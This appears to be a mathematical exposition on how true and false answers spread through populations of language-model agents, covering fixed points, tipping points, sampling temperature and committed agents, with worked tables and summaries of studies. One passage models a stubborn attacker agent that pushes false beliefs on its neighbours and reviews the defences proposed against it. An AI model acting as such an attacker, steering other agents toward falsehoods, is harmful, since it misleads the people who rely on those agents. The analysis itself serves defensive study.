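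Uniqueness depends on how steep Φ is. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts log-odds into a probability, has slope σ(1 − σ). This is largest for an undecided agent, at ½ × ½ = ¼, which is where the 4 in the theorem comes from. If r changes by a small amount, the log-odds change by at most S times that amount and the switching probability by at most S/4 times. Averaging over inboxes can't make the response steeper, so A has a slope of at most S_H/4 and B of at most S_T/4 in size. By the quotient rule, the slope of a group's settled share is

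(A′·B + |B′|·A)/(A + B)² ≤ max(S_H, S_T)/(4(A + B)) ≤ max(S_H, S_T)/(4η)

Φ is a weighted average of settled shares, so the same limit applies to it. If the limit is below 1, Φ moves any two values of y closer together. Two fixed points would have to stay the same distance apart, so there can't be two.

Jain and colleagues analyze stability using the equation dy/dt = Φ(y) − y. Below the only fixed point, Φ(y) is greater than y, so y rises, and above it y falls. Therefore y moves toward the fixed point from any starting value.

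### Applying the slope bound

The bound is simplest for agents that do not see their own answer. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), for example, agents update one at a time, and each reads a shuffled list of every other agent's opinion but not its own. This makes η = 1. In a large population the list shows the true share almost exactly, and a logistic response gives the map

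F(x) = σ(h + c(2x − 1))

Here h is the log-odds at an even mix, and the coupling c is the change in log-odds from an even mix to a unanimous inbox. The earlier table gave the change from one unanimous inbox to the other, so c is half that figure. The steepness S is 2c, so the condition S/4 < 1 becomes c < 2.

| Field (h) | Coupling (c) | Slope bound (c/2) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.500 |
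| −1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.021, 0.500, 0.979 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.997 |

When h = 0, the bound is exact, because two more fixed points appear as soon as c exceeds 2. It is not exact in general. In the last row, c = 4 and h = 2 violate the bound, but there is still only one fixed point, because the field lifts the curve so far that it is already well above the diagonal before it becomes steep. Satisfying the bound therefore guarantees a single fixed point, but a population that violates it may have one or several.

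Computing F(x) − x at closely spaced values from 0 to 1 and counting the sign changes is safer than checking the slope only at x = ½. Fukushima warns that with a nonzero field, a slope above 1 at x = ½ is neither necessary nor sufficient for bistability. With h = 1.2 and c = 4, the slope there is 1.42, but the map has only one fixed point. With h = 2.5 and c = 6, the slope is only 0.84, but the map has three fixed points, at 0.056, 0.141 and nearly 1.

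The bound is often inconclusive for Fukushima's measurements of llama3.1:8b. Counted from an even mix, the couplings run from 1.8 for one message to 3.7 for twelve, and only the one-message coupling is below 2. The bound is hardly needed in that case, because the map is a straight line. With five messages the bound is about 1.5, which is inconclusive. Averaging the measured rule over all possible five-message inboxes, with the average field of 0.94, gives a single fixed point at a true share of 0.93.

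Persistence makes the bound harder to satisfy. Fukushima's persistence term of 1.91 can lower η to 0.56, and the condition becomes c < 1.11. But with h = 0, extra fixed points appear only when c exceeds 1.39. As persistence grows, the bound's limit on c falls towards 0, while the threshold for extra fixed points stays at or above 1, so the bound is almost useless for very persistent agents even when the fixed point is unique.

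*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* has a version of the theorem for agents that can also answer "don't know". It requires every probability of moving between the three answers, or of staying with one, to be at least ε. It also requires L < 3ε, where L limits how much those probabilities change as the population changes. Together these conditions are very demanding. If an agent moves from the true answer to the false one only 1 per cent of the time, L has to be below 0.03. Switching the whole population from true to false could then change each probability by at most three percentage points. In the two-state theorem, B can be small as long as A is large, because only their sum matters.

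### A unique fixed point can be a bad one

Uniqueness does not determine where the fixed point lies. In the second row of the table, the agents give the true answer 27 per cent of the time when their sources are evenly split. The population ends with a true share of 10 per cent, even if every agent starts with the true answer. The theorem guarantees that the population moves to its fixed point, whether the true share falls, as it does here, or rises.

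A population can have a low fixed point even if its agents lean towards the true answer on their own. Suppose the field in the five-message calculation is 0.3 instead of 0.94. An agent with an empty inbox then answers correctly 57 per cent of the time, but the population still has only one fixed point, at about 0.06, because false-side messages outweigh true-side ones in inboxes of this size.

Fukushima did the same calculation for four other claims, with fields from 0.16 to 0.55, and got similar results. For three of them, the map had a single fixed point, at a true share between 0.02 and 0.11. Starting with a larger share of accurate agents would not change the long-run forecast for these claims. The forecaster would instead have to look for a change in the field, the message weights or the number of messages that agents read.

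### Stability in the full network

The equation dy/dt = Φ(y) − y is a simplification. It treats every group of agents as already settled for the current y, when in fact the groups take time to respond. The full equations have one true share x_k for each number of sources:

dx_k/dt = A(y)(1 − x_k) − B(y)·x_k, with y = sum over k of w·x_k

The equations for separate groups have the same fixed points as the one-variable equation, but the one-variable proof does not show that these points are stable when the groups move separately. Linearising the equations, which means following only small disturbances, does show this.

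Suppose each x_k is off its fixed value by a small amount ξ, which puts y off by ζ, the weighted sum of these amounts. To first order,

dξ/dt = −(A + B)·ξ + g·ζ

where g = A′(1 − x_k) − B′·x_k measures how strongly the group responds to y. Under monotone influence, g is never negative. If the disturbance grows in proportion to e^(λt), then ξ = g·ζ/(λ + A + B) in each group. Taking the weighted sum over groups and dividing by ζ gives

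1 = sum over k of w·g/(λ + A + B)

At λ = 0 the right-hand side equals the slope of Φ, because g/(A + B) is the slope of a group's settled share. The right-hand side falls as λ increases. If the slope of Φ is below 1, no real λ ≥ 0 satisfies the equation. A complex λ with a positive real part doesn't satisfy it either, because it makes the sum smaller in magnitude than at λ = 0. So all small disturbances die out. If the slope is above 1, some positive λ satisfies the equation and a disturbance grows. The slope of Φ therefore determines local stability in the full network, as it does in the simplified equation.

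Angeli and Sontag, in *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, proved that the same test works for a broad class of systems with positive feedback, including chains of chemical reactions in cells. They also showed that almost every starting state in these systems leads to a fixed point where the slope is below 1. If there is only one fixed point, every starting state leads to it under mild further conditions. The group equations belong to this class as long as agents respond positively to their sources, so Jain and colleagues' global conclusion also holds for the full network.

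The simplified equation gets the settling speed wrong. If all agents have the same number of sources, the full equations reduce to dy/dt = (A + B)(Φ(y) − y). With A + B = 0.1, the population takes ten times as long to settle as the simplified equation predicts. Jain and colleagues fitted the full equations, rather than the simplified one, to the trajectories of running networks.

Linearising also works for agents that remember earlier exchanges, but it then needs one variable for each possible memory. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) does this for populations in which all agents share the same memory. The largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations is the growth rate of the most persistent disturbance. If it is negative, the population is stable, and the eigenvalue's magnitude determines how quickly the population recovers.

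### When everyone answers at once

So far the agents have updated one at a time. If they all update together in rounds, the true share jumps from x to F(x) and can overshoot the fixed point. Stability then requires the slope of F to be above −1 as well as below 1. The slope is zero or more when agents follow their sources and tend to keep their own answers, so the extra condition holds. With contrarians, which tend to choose the opposite of what they hear, the slope can be −1 or lower.

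With h = 0 and c = −4, the only fixed point is 0.5, where the slope is −2. A population that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.31, then 0.82, 0.07 and 0.97, and eventually alternates between 0.021 and 0.979. If the same agents updated one at a time, they would settle at 0.5, because each would react to the changes the others had already made.

Bagnoli and Rechtman (2015), in *Bifurcations in models of a society of reasonable contrarians and conformists*, studied a mixed population that updates in this way. Each agent responds to 20 random others, and the contrarians usually join any majority above 90 per cent. In their calculations, one opinion gains a lasting majority if more than about 68 per cent of agents are conformists, and the initial opinions determine which. With 32 to 68 per cent conformists, the population settles at an even split. With 7 to 32 per cent, the share holding each opinion alternates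 between two values, and below 7 per cent it is mostly chaotic. These percentages depend on how steeply agents respond and how many others they respond to, but the alternation does not depend on this rule. Borghesi and Galam (2006), in *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming*, also found it in a model where agents meet in groups of three and some oppose whichever opinion currently leads. In that model, the majority alternates once these contrarians exceed 30.1 per cent of the population.

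The distinction matters for language models because experimenters often run them in parallel. Jain and colleagues' theorem assumes one interaction at a time, but in their main experiments 100 agents answered simultaneously in each of ten rounds. A forecaster can rule out this alternation by measuring the slope at the fixed point, or avoid it by having agents answer one at a time in random order.

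### How added computation moves the fixed point

Suppose every agent gets a little more computation, so that the incentive u rises. The fixed point satisfies y = Φ(y, u), and differentiating both sides gives

dy/du = (∂Φ/∂u)/(1 − slope)

The numerator is the direct effect, with everyone's sources held fixed. The agents then hear slightly more true answers and improve further, by the direct effect multiplied by the slope. Each later improvement is the previous one multiplied by the slope, and the series 1 + slope + slope² + … adds up to 1/(1 − slope).

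For one group of agents, the direct effect comes from a rise in A and a fall in B:

∂Φ/∂u = (A_u·B + A·B_u)/(A + B)²

Here A_u is the rate at which A rises with u, and B_u is the rate at which B falls with u. Each is the average over inboxes of the change in log-odds times σ(1 − σ), so computation affects undecided agents most. With several groups, the forecaster averages the direct effects using the weights w, so improving agents with many listeners raises y the most. Jain and colleagues tested a related idea by giving correct documents to influential agents.

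The table shows what happens in the logistic map when extra computation raises the field by 0.1.

| Field (h) | Coupling (c) | Fixed point | 1/(1 − slope) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.100 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the population gains almost four times as much as isolated agents would. In the third row, the agents have the same coupling, but most of them already agree on the false answer, so the same improvement has little effect. Testing extra computation on a single agent can therefore greatly underestimate its value to an undecided population. The formula is reliable only for small changes, and this restriction is strictest when the slope is close to 1 and the factor is very large.

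The theorem assumes that computation helps, but an agent that reasons for longer could also talk itself out of a correct answer, which would lower Δ_T. In networks of 100 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Jain and colleagues found that more steps of deliberation before each answer led to a higher final true share, with diminishing returns. These agents could also answer "don't know", so the experiment supports the assumed direction of the effect but does not test the formula.

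When the map has three fixed points, the formula applies to each separately. As u increases, the two stable points rise. The tipping point between them falls, because the slope there is above 1 and 1 − slope is therefore negative. With more computation, the population can therefore reach the mostly true outcome from a lower starting share.

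## Finding the starting share that decides between two outcomes

A population with three fixed points can end up mostly true or mostly false. It is *bistable*, meaning that two of its fixed points are stable. The unstable fixed point between them is the *tipping point*. If the true share starts above the tipping point, the population moves to the mostly true outcome, and if it starts below, the population moves to the mostly false one. Anyone who knows the update rule can calculate the tipping point before running the population.

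### Why agreement creates a tipping point

Suppose an agent reads the answers of two random agents and considers switching only if both contradict its own. A false agent reads two true answers with probability x² and then switches with probability p. A true agent reads two false answers with probability (1 − x)² and then switches with probability q. The net flow is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(px − q(1 − x))

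The rate of change of the true share is zero when the share is 0, 1 or q/(p + q), which is 0.4 if p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. In a population of a hundred agents with a true share of 0.3, about 3.8 agents per unit of time switch to the true answer and 5.9 switch away from it, so the true share falls even though true messages are more persuasive. At a true share of 0.5, the flows are 7.5 and 5.0, so the true share rises.

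If one message were enough to convert an agent, the same p and q would give dx/dt = 0.2·x(1 − x), and the true answer would spread from any starting share above zero. Requiring a pair to agree puts the rarer answer at a disadvantage, because pairs that agree on it are rarer still. When 10 per cent of agents hold the true answer, 1 pair in 100 agrees on it, while 81 agree on the false one.

The tipping point also depends on what agents do when the pair disagrees. *Social Influence and Consensus Building* (Mullick and Sen, 2024) studies agents that always follow a unanimous pair. When the pair is split, they adopt the favoured answer with probability b and the other with probability 1 − b. The equation then reduces to dx/dt = (2b − 1)x(1 − x), which has no tipping point. If b = ½, for example, split pairs convert more agents away from the majority answer than towards it, because more agents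 hold that answer. This exactly cancels the advantage that the majority gets from unanimous pairs. A forecaster therefore has to measure how agents respond to split pairs as well as unanimous ones.

### Majority, q-voter and threshold models

In Krapivsky and Redner's *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, a random group with an odd number of members adopts its majority's answer, and the process repeats with another group. For groups of three in a large population, the rate of change of x is x(1 − x)(2x − 1), as in the equation above with p = q = 1. The tipping point is ½, so a 60 per cent majority is almost certain to win. In the voter model, it would win only 60 per cent of the time.

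Groups with an even number of members can tie. In *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, Galam modelled a public debate about a reform and assumed that tied groups reject it, because people in doubt keep the status quo. A group of four then adopts the reform only if at least three members support it, which gives the map F(x) = x⁴ + 4x³(1 − x) and a tipping point of about 0.77. With a mixture of group sizes from one to six, Galam found a tipping point of about 0.74. Initial support of 70 per cent fell to 51 per cent after five rounds and to zero after eleven. A population of agents could lose a large true majority in the same way if each agent answers "false" whenever its messages are evenly balanced.

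In the q-voter model, an agent consults q others and adopts their answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the agent switches its answer with probability ε. Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras derived the rate equation for a fully connected network in *The non-linear q-voter model* (2009). For q = 2 it is dx/dt = (1 − 2ε)x(1 − x)(2x − 1), where x is the share of agents holding a given answer. The tipping point is ½ when ε is below ½. At ε = ½ the model becomes the voter model, and above that value an even split is the stable outcome.

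When each agent consults four others and ε lies between 3/14 and 1/4, all true, all false and an even split are all stable, with a tipping point on each side of the even split. At ε = 0.23, the tipping points are at 0.18 and 0.82, so a population that starts at 0.7 moves to an even split, while one that starts at 0.85 becomes unanimous. A forecaster who stopped searching after finding one tipping point would miss the other. The range of ε is narrow, though, and Castellano and colleagues found that random fluctuations remove the effect when agents consult only their neighbours on a grid.

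Models of competition between languages show how the tipping point depends on the strength of reinforcement. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* describes a model by Abrams and Strogatz in which speakers switch according to

dx/dt = s(1 − x)xᵃ − (1 − s)x(1 − x)ᵃ

Here x is the share speaking one language, s is that language's relative status, and the exponent a measures how strongly people prefer a widely spoken language. With a = 2 and s = 0.6, the equation becomes the one for two agreeing agents. *Dynamics of two languages competing on a network* (2021) gives a general formula for the tipping point when a is above 1. In this notation, the odds x/(1 − x) at the tipping point are ((1 − s)/s) raised to the power 1/(a − 1). For s = 0.6, the tipping point is 0.12 when a = 1.2, 0.40 when a = 2 and 0.47 when a = 5. When reinforcement is weak (a just above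 1), the more persuasive answer wins from almost any starting share. When reinforcement is strong (a large), the initial majority usually wins, and persuasiveness matters only in close contests.

In threshold models, each person has a fixed threshold. Galam cites Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter for these models. *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading* explains that people compare their threshold with the share of the population that has already adopted the new choice. If they can also switch back, F(x) is the fraction of people whose threshold is at most x. When most thresholds are near a middle value, F rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, and it can cross the diagonal three times.

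### A worked logistic example

Agents that follow the logistic map F(x) = σ(h + c(2x − 1)) can produce the same S-shape without fixed thresholds. With c = 4 and h = 0.5, an agent with an evenly mixed inbox gives the true answer 62 per cent of the time. The map then has stable fixed points at 0.040 and 0.988 and a tipping point at 0.372. The slope at a fixed point is 2c·x(1 − x), which is 0.31 at the lower stable point, 0.10 at the upper one and 1.87 at the tipping point.

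The table shows the expected true share for two populations with slightly different starts.

| Round | Start at 0.35 | Start at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

In a population of a hundred, the two starts differ by only five agents. Both populations have a false majority after two rounds, so the direction of change is a better indicator of the outcome than the majority is. That direction is hard to see at first, because a small distance from the tipping point grows by a factor of only about 1.9 per round.

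The population can settle on true content here even when only a minority of agents hold it at the start, because the field h is positive. If h were −0.5, the tipping point would be 0.628, and a population that started with 60 per cent of agents holding true content would settle on false content.

### The fold

As h rises, the tipping point and the mostly false fixed point move towards each other. They meet at a *fold* and vanish, leaving only the mostly true outcome.

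| Field (h), with c = 4 | Mostly false | Tipping point | Mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.988 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.993 |
| 1.2 | none | none | 0.994 |

At the fold, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so F(x) = x and the slope is 1. Setting 2c·x(1 − x) = 1 with c = 4 gives x(1 − x) = 1/8, whose roots are 0.146 and 0.854. The field follows from the fixed-point condition at x = 0.146:

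h = ln(x/(1 − x)) − c(2x − 1) = −1.76 + 2.83 ≈ 1.07

The other root gives h ≈ −1.07, and below that value the mostly true outcome no longer exists. The starting share therefore matters only if h is between −1.07 and 1.07.

For other couplings, the roots are (1 ± √(1 − 2/c))/2. They are real only if c is at least 2, which agrees with the slope bound. The folds lie at h = ±0.42 for c = 3 and at h = ±2.61 for c = 6, so the more strongly agents follow one another, the wider the range of fields in which the starting share affects the outcome.

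A fold also means a temporary improvement can have a permanent effect. Suppose the population is at its mostly false outcome with the field h at 0.5, and someone raises h to 1.2, for example by giving every agent a reliable document. The true share climbs slowly at first because the curve still runs close to the diagonal near the vanished fixed points. It reaches 0.34 after ten rounds and 0.49 after eleven. If the document is removed after ten rounds, the share is still below the original tipping point of 0.372 and falls back to 0.04. If it is removed one round later, the share keeps rising to 0.99.

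Fukushima looked for a fold by varying the number of messages instead of the field. The rule measured on llama3.1:8b implied that the mostly false outcome would disappear once agents read fewer than about 6.4 others on average. That figure assumes the average field of the original claims, which was too high for the new claims.

### Biased consensus in language-model debates

Low sampling temperature can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a spin model of a debate. Agents choose independently in the opening round, then repeatedly see one another's latest choices and choose again. In the notation used here, Okawa's map is the logistic map with

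c = 2λz/T

where λ is the influence of each agent that a model reads, z is the average number of agents it reads, and T is the sampling temperature. Okawa's condition for the transition to a collective norm is that λz/T exceeds roughly 1, which is the same as c > 2. Reading fewer agents, conforming less or sampling at a higher temperature should all make a biased consensus less likely.

Okawa tested this with two tasks that have no correct answer. In one, agents chose between two neutral symbols, and in the other, they assigned work to either a man or a woman. To vary the bias in small steps, Okawa used a setting that raises or lowers a model's probability of producing a chosen word. Weak biases produced nearly unanimous groups at low temperatures but not at high ones.

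More realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built investment portfolios, and at low temperatures they agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios concentrated in American stocks. In groups of six GPT-3.5 agents that compared the quality of answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a preference for GPT-3.5's own answers spread in the same way. Low temperatures reduced performance on both tasks. Mixing agents with different temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance. The model predicts this because averaging several response curves makes the combined curve less steep.

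A debate has two possible outcomes only if c > 2 and the field lies between the folds. A strong shared preference is enough to produce a biased consensus, even without a tipping point.

Temperature affects both explanations, because lowering it raises the field and the coupling in the same proportion. In the worked example, halving the temperature gives c = 8 and h = 1, and the tipping point moves from 0.37 to 0.42. Doubling it gives c = 2 and h = 0.25. This removes the mostly false outcome and leaves a single fixed point, the mostly true outcome, which falls from 0.99 to 0.83.

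Okawa's fits suggest that the explanation differs between models. On the task with the man and the woman, DeepSeek V3 had the strongest positive λ, while the GPT models had negative values. A negative λ cannot meet the condition, so any consensus among those models would have to come from a shared preference. Okawa's groups also made their own opening choices. A clearer test for a tipping point would cancel the bias with the word-probability setting, start most agents on one symbol in some runs and on the other symbol in the rest, and check whether the initial majority wins in both cases.

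El and colleagues found indirect evidence of strong coupling in their communities. They reran their fitted rule for 500 steps at each of 41 artificial temperatures to find the critical temperature, where the group's overall opinion fluctuates most. The fitted communities were below this temperature, where agents line up with one another. This explains why weak opinions grew stronger as the agents talked, but a strong enough field may still leave only one side on which the agents can line up.

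### When the start hardly matters

Yazici and colleagues had groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents talk for 80 rounds and found that final opinions depended mainly on the subject under discussion. Forecasts from DeGroot averaging typically missed the final opinion by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers reduced the final opinions to "for" or "against", the forecasts were right 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

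Most of these runs could not have revealed a tipping point far from the middle. Each agent started for, neutral or against with equal probability, so the average starting opinion of 20 agents lies between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95 per cent of runs. If the tipping point were at 0.2, nearly every group would start above it and reach the same outcome, and the starting average would seem irrelevant even though a start below 0.2 would have led to the other outcome.

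Yazici and colleagues got stronger evidence from 150 further runs on bitcoin and veganism that each started with a large majority on one side. Groups that started mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could end up against it. For veganism, the bias was in the opposite direction. These results rule out a tipping point near the middle with two firmly stable outcomes, because large majorities on either side would then have persisted.

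Two fixed-point structures fit these results. One is a single fixed point for each subject, as in the logistic map with c = 4 and h = 1.2, where every starting share leads to 0.994. The other is a pair of stable points with a tipping point close to one end. With c = 4 and h = −1, for example, the tipping point is at 0.79, so a group that starts with 75 per cent in favour would end up against, while one that starts with 85 per cent would stay in favour. Repeated runs from 95 per cent in favour could show which structure is correct. With a single fixed point, every run would eventually turn against the proposal. If some runs stayed in favour however long they continued, there would have to be another stable point.

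The starting share can also have little effect on the outcome when a population prefers neither answer. *Majority versus minority dynamics* describes groups of three that sometimes adopt their majority's answer and sometimes their minority's. If they follow the minority more than a third of the time, a large population moves towards an even split. If chance eventually makes it unanimous, either answer is about equally likely to win from nearly any starting share. This mechanism would not explain why Yazici and colleagues' groups turned against bitcoin but in favour of veganism.

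This is consistent with Okawa's account. Even when coupling is strong, the outcome of a debate doesn't depend on the starting share if the field lies beyond the fold. In Yazici and colleagues' groups, disagreement faded faster on better-connected networks, which suggests that the agents influenced one another. Their preference on each subject may have been strong enough to determine which opinion they settled on. Because their opinions were scores rather than one of two states, the two-state map can suggest the structure but not the exact position of a tipping point.

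### Why the experimenter has to assign the starting share

If agents choose their own starting answers, plotting the outcomes of many populations against their starting shares can be a badly misleading way to find a tipping point, because an easy question raises both the starting share and the final one.

Suppose a set of questions contains easy ones with h = 1.5 and hard ones with h = −1.5, and the coupling is only 1. Before reading any messages, 82 per cent of agents answer an easy question correctly and 18 per cent answer a hard one correctly. The populations then settle at 91 per cent and 9 per cent. Each question has only one fixed point, so a population that started an easy question with 10 per cent true answers would still reach 91 per cent. The plot nevertheless seems to show a tipping point somewhere in the middle, because every population that starts with a true majority ends up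 mostly true and every other one ends up mostly false.

The agents in El and colleagues' communities formed their starting answers from the question and their personas. The table gives the results of Fukushima's reanalysis of these communities for each model.

| Model | Variance in starting share that lies between questions | Correlation of start and outcome, all questions | Same correlation within questions |
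|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n | 99.5% | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.1% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.3% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

For Gemma-3n, the starting share predicts the outcome very well when all questions are pooled, but the correlation almost disappears among communities that faced the same question. Those communities nearly always started at almost the same share, so the data vary too little to measure the effect of the start. On one easy question, communities that started with only 15 per cent true answers reached the true outcome in all 32 runs.

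Fukushima first estimated the starting share at which half of Gemma-3n's communities settle on true content by treating every community as independent, and got a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.32. Treating each question as the independent unit widened the interval to between 0.16 and 0.42. Adding more communities would not narrow this interval unless they covered more questions. Even the wider interval describes a mixture of questions, and it may be that none of the individual questions has a tipping point inside it.

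The same problem affects El and colleagues' finding that false majorities turned true more often than true majorities turned false. Either a tipping point below one half or a positive field on most questions with no tipping point would produce this pattern.

Assigning the starting answers keeps the starting share from depending on the question's difficulty. In Fukushima's own experiments, a random subset of the 32 agents began with the true answer and the rest with the false one, regardless of what they would have said on their own. The agents then wrote messages supporting their assigned answers. The random choice matters because giving the true answer to the agents most inclined to keep it would mix the effect of the starting share with the effect of the agents' personas.

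For each claim, the experimenter repeats this at several starting shares and estimates the starting share at which half the runs settle on true, as Fukushima did to locate tipping points in populations of qwen3:8b. The starting shares should extend close to 0 and 1, because if every start between 0.2 and 0.8 leads to the same outcome, the population may have either a single fixed point or a tipping point outside that range.

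## Adding agents and sources that never change

In the populations so far, every agent could change its answer, and nothing outside the population kept pushing it in one direction. Real populations often contain something that never changes, such as an account that repeats one claim whatever it hears, or a document that stays in every agent's prompt. A forecaster has to treat these differently from starting opinions because they influence the agents in every round.

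### Starting opinions and permanent sources

The logistic example with a coupling of 4 and a field of 0.5 has stable fixed points at 0.040 and 0.988 and a tipping point at 0.372. Seventy per cent of the agents start with the true answer. A document supporting the false answer lowers an agent's log-odds by 2 whenever it is in the agent's prompt.

If the document is present for only one round, the true share drops to 0.52. That is still above the tipping point, so the share recovers to 0.988. If the document stays, the field is −1.5 in every round, which is beyond the fold at −1.07. The map then has a single fixed point, at 0.004, and every starting share leads there. Unlike a starting opinion, which only sets where the population starts, the permanent document changes the map. A forecaster can measure this change by repeating the single-agent queries with the document in the prompt.

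Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, make the same distinction for graded beliefs. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a permanent pull to DeGroot averaging:

next belief = γ·s + (1 − γ)·(α·b + (1 − α)·m)

Here b is the agent's present belief, m is the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs, and α is the weight the agent gives to b. The *innate belief* s never changes, and γ is the strength of its pull. For a language model, s stands for a bias from training, the system prompt or both. Abedini and colleagues found that the model closely matched discussions among agents from several model families.

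Suppose one attacker always reports a belief of 0 in the truth, while the other agents have an innate belief of 1 and α = 0. If each of them gives the attacker a weight of w, they settle at a belief of γ/(γ + (1 − γ)w), regardless of their starting beliefs. In a group of six where everyone weighs the other five equally, w is 0.2, and γ = 0.1 gives a belief of 0.36. Raising γ to 0.3 gives 0.68, while keeping γ at 0.1 and enlarging the group to a hundred agents gives 0.92. If γ is zero, the attacker eventually convinces everyone, however large the group.

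Abedini and colleagues recommend the same protections: more honest agents, a stronger pull towards innate beliefs, or less trust in possible attackers. But larger groups cost more to run, and very stubborn agents struggle to agree. They prefer a defence in which agents lower their trust in suspicious neighbours as the discussion proceeds, which limited the attackers' influence in their experiments.

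### Committed agents among copiers

A *committed agent* always sends the same answer. Physicists often call such agents zealots, and economists call them stubborn agents. In *Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond* (2025), Starnini, Baumann, Galla and colleagues trace the idea to Galam and Moscovici (1991) and to Mobilia's *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?* (2003).

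Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, put committed agents on both sides. Suppose N agents copy one another at random, except that z₁ of them always give the true answer and z₀ always give the false one. That leaves S ordinary agents, of whom n hold the true answer. If each ordinary agent copies someone once per unit of time, n changes through two flows:

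gain = (S − n)(n + z₁)/N

loss = n(S − n + z₀)/N

Both flows contain n(S − n)/N, which is the copying among ordinary agents, so this part cancels:

dn/dt = (z₁(S − n) − z₀·n)/N

The right-hand side is zero when n/S = z₁/(z₁ + z₀). The average true share among ordinary agents therefore equals the true share among committed ones. This is the noisy voter model with e = z₁/N and d = z₀/N, because copying a committed agent has the same effect as a spontaneous correction or error.

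Tracing an answer backwards gives the same result. An ordinary agent copied its answer from someone, who copied it from someone else, and in the long run the chain ends at a committed agent. Since agents choose whom to copy at random, the chain is equally likely to end at any committed agent. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) mentions an earlier analysis of the voter model that used this approach, called coalescing random walks.

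With two committed true agents and one committed false agent among a thousand, the true share averages two thirds wherever the population starts, but at any one moment it could be almost anything. Chinellato, de Aguiar and colleagues (2007) derived the exact long-run distribution in *Dynamical Response of Networks under External Perturbations*. In this case, the probability that m ordinary agents hold the true answer is proportional to m + 1. The true share has a standard deviation of 0.24, and most agents hold the false answer a quarter of the time.

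The table compares this population with two others of the same size and average. The last column shows how long it takes the gap between the expected share and its average to halve.

| Committed true | Committed false | Average true share | Standard deviation | Time with a false majority | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.24 | 25% | 231 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.667 | 0.09 | 3% | 23 |
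| 200 | 100 | 0.667 | 0.03 | almost none | 2.3 |

Mobilia and colleagues found that the spread of opinion around its average depends on the number of committed agents, not on their fraction of the population. Two committed agents against one would therefore leave a million copiers just as unpredictable as a thousand. A forecaster can calculate the average from the ratio of committed agents on each side, but can usefully forecast a particular moment only if there are enough committed agents.

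With one committed agent on each side, every possible share of agents holding the true content is equally likely. Chinellato and colleagues also considered weaker sources, such as one present only part of the time. With these weaker sources, the population spends most of its time near unanimity and occasionally switches from one side to the other. They point out that a candidate in such a population could win a landslide without any solid support.

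If only one side has committed agents, the formula gives 0 or 1. A single agent committed to the true content eventually converts all 999 copiers, although the expected share of agents holding the false content takes 693 units of time to halve. When both sides have committed agents, agreement never lasts. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) proves that, under general conditions, stubborn agents also prevent the others from ever reaching a consensus when beliefs are graded.

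### Committed agents in a bistable population

The ratio formula applies only to agents that copy one message at a time. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* also covers ordinary agents that switch only after hearing two agents who both contradict them. If both sides have the same number of committed agents, and each group is less than a quarter of the population, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting state determines which one the population reaches. At 10 per cent on each side, the ordinary agents settle at a true share of either 0.02 or 0.98, while copiers would average 0.5. Above a quarter on each side, an even split is the only fixed point. Starnini and colleagues describe a similar change in a nonlinear voter model, where the distribution of opinions goes from two peaks to one as the number of committed agents rises.

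In the logistic map, let a fraction z of the population be permanently false, and let x now be the true share among the ordinary agents. Only (1 − z)x of all messages are true, so the map becomes

F(x) = σ(h + c(2(1 − z)x − 1)) = σ((h − cz) + c(1 − z)(2x − 1))

This is the original map with a field of h − cz and a coupling of c(1 − z). Committed false agents lower the field, and they also make ordinary agents less responsive to one another, because part of every inbox no longer varies. The table shows the fixed points for c = 4 and h = 0.5.

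| Committed false (z) | Field | Coupling | Mostly false | Tipping point | Mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.988 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.038 | 0.469 | 0.970 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | 3.20 | 0.037 | 0.630 | 0.912 |
| 0.23 | −0.42 | 3.08 | 0.036 | 0.728 | 0.851 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 3.00 | 0.036 | none | none |

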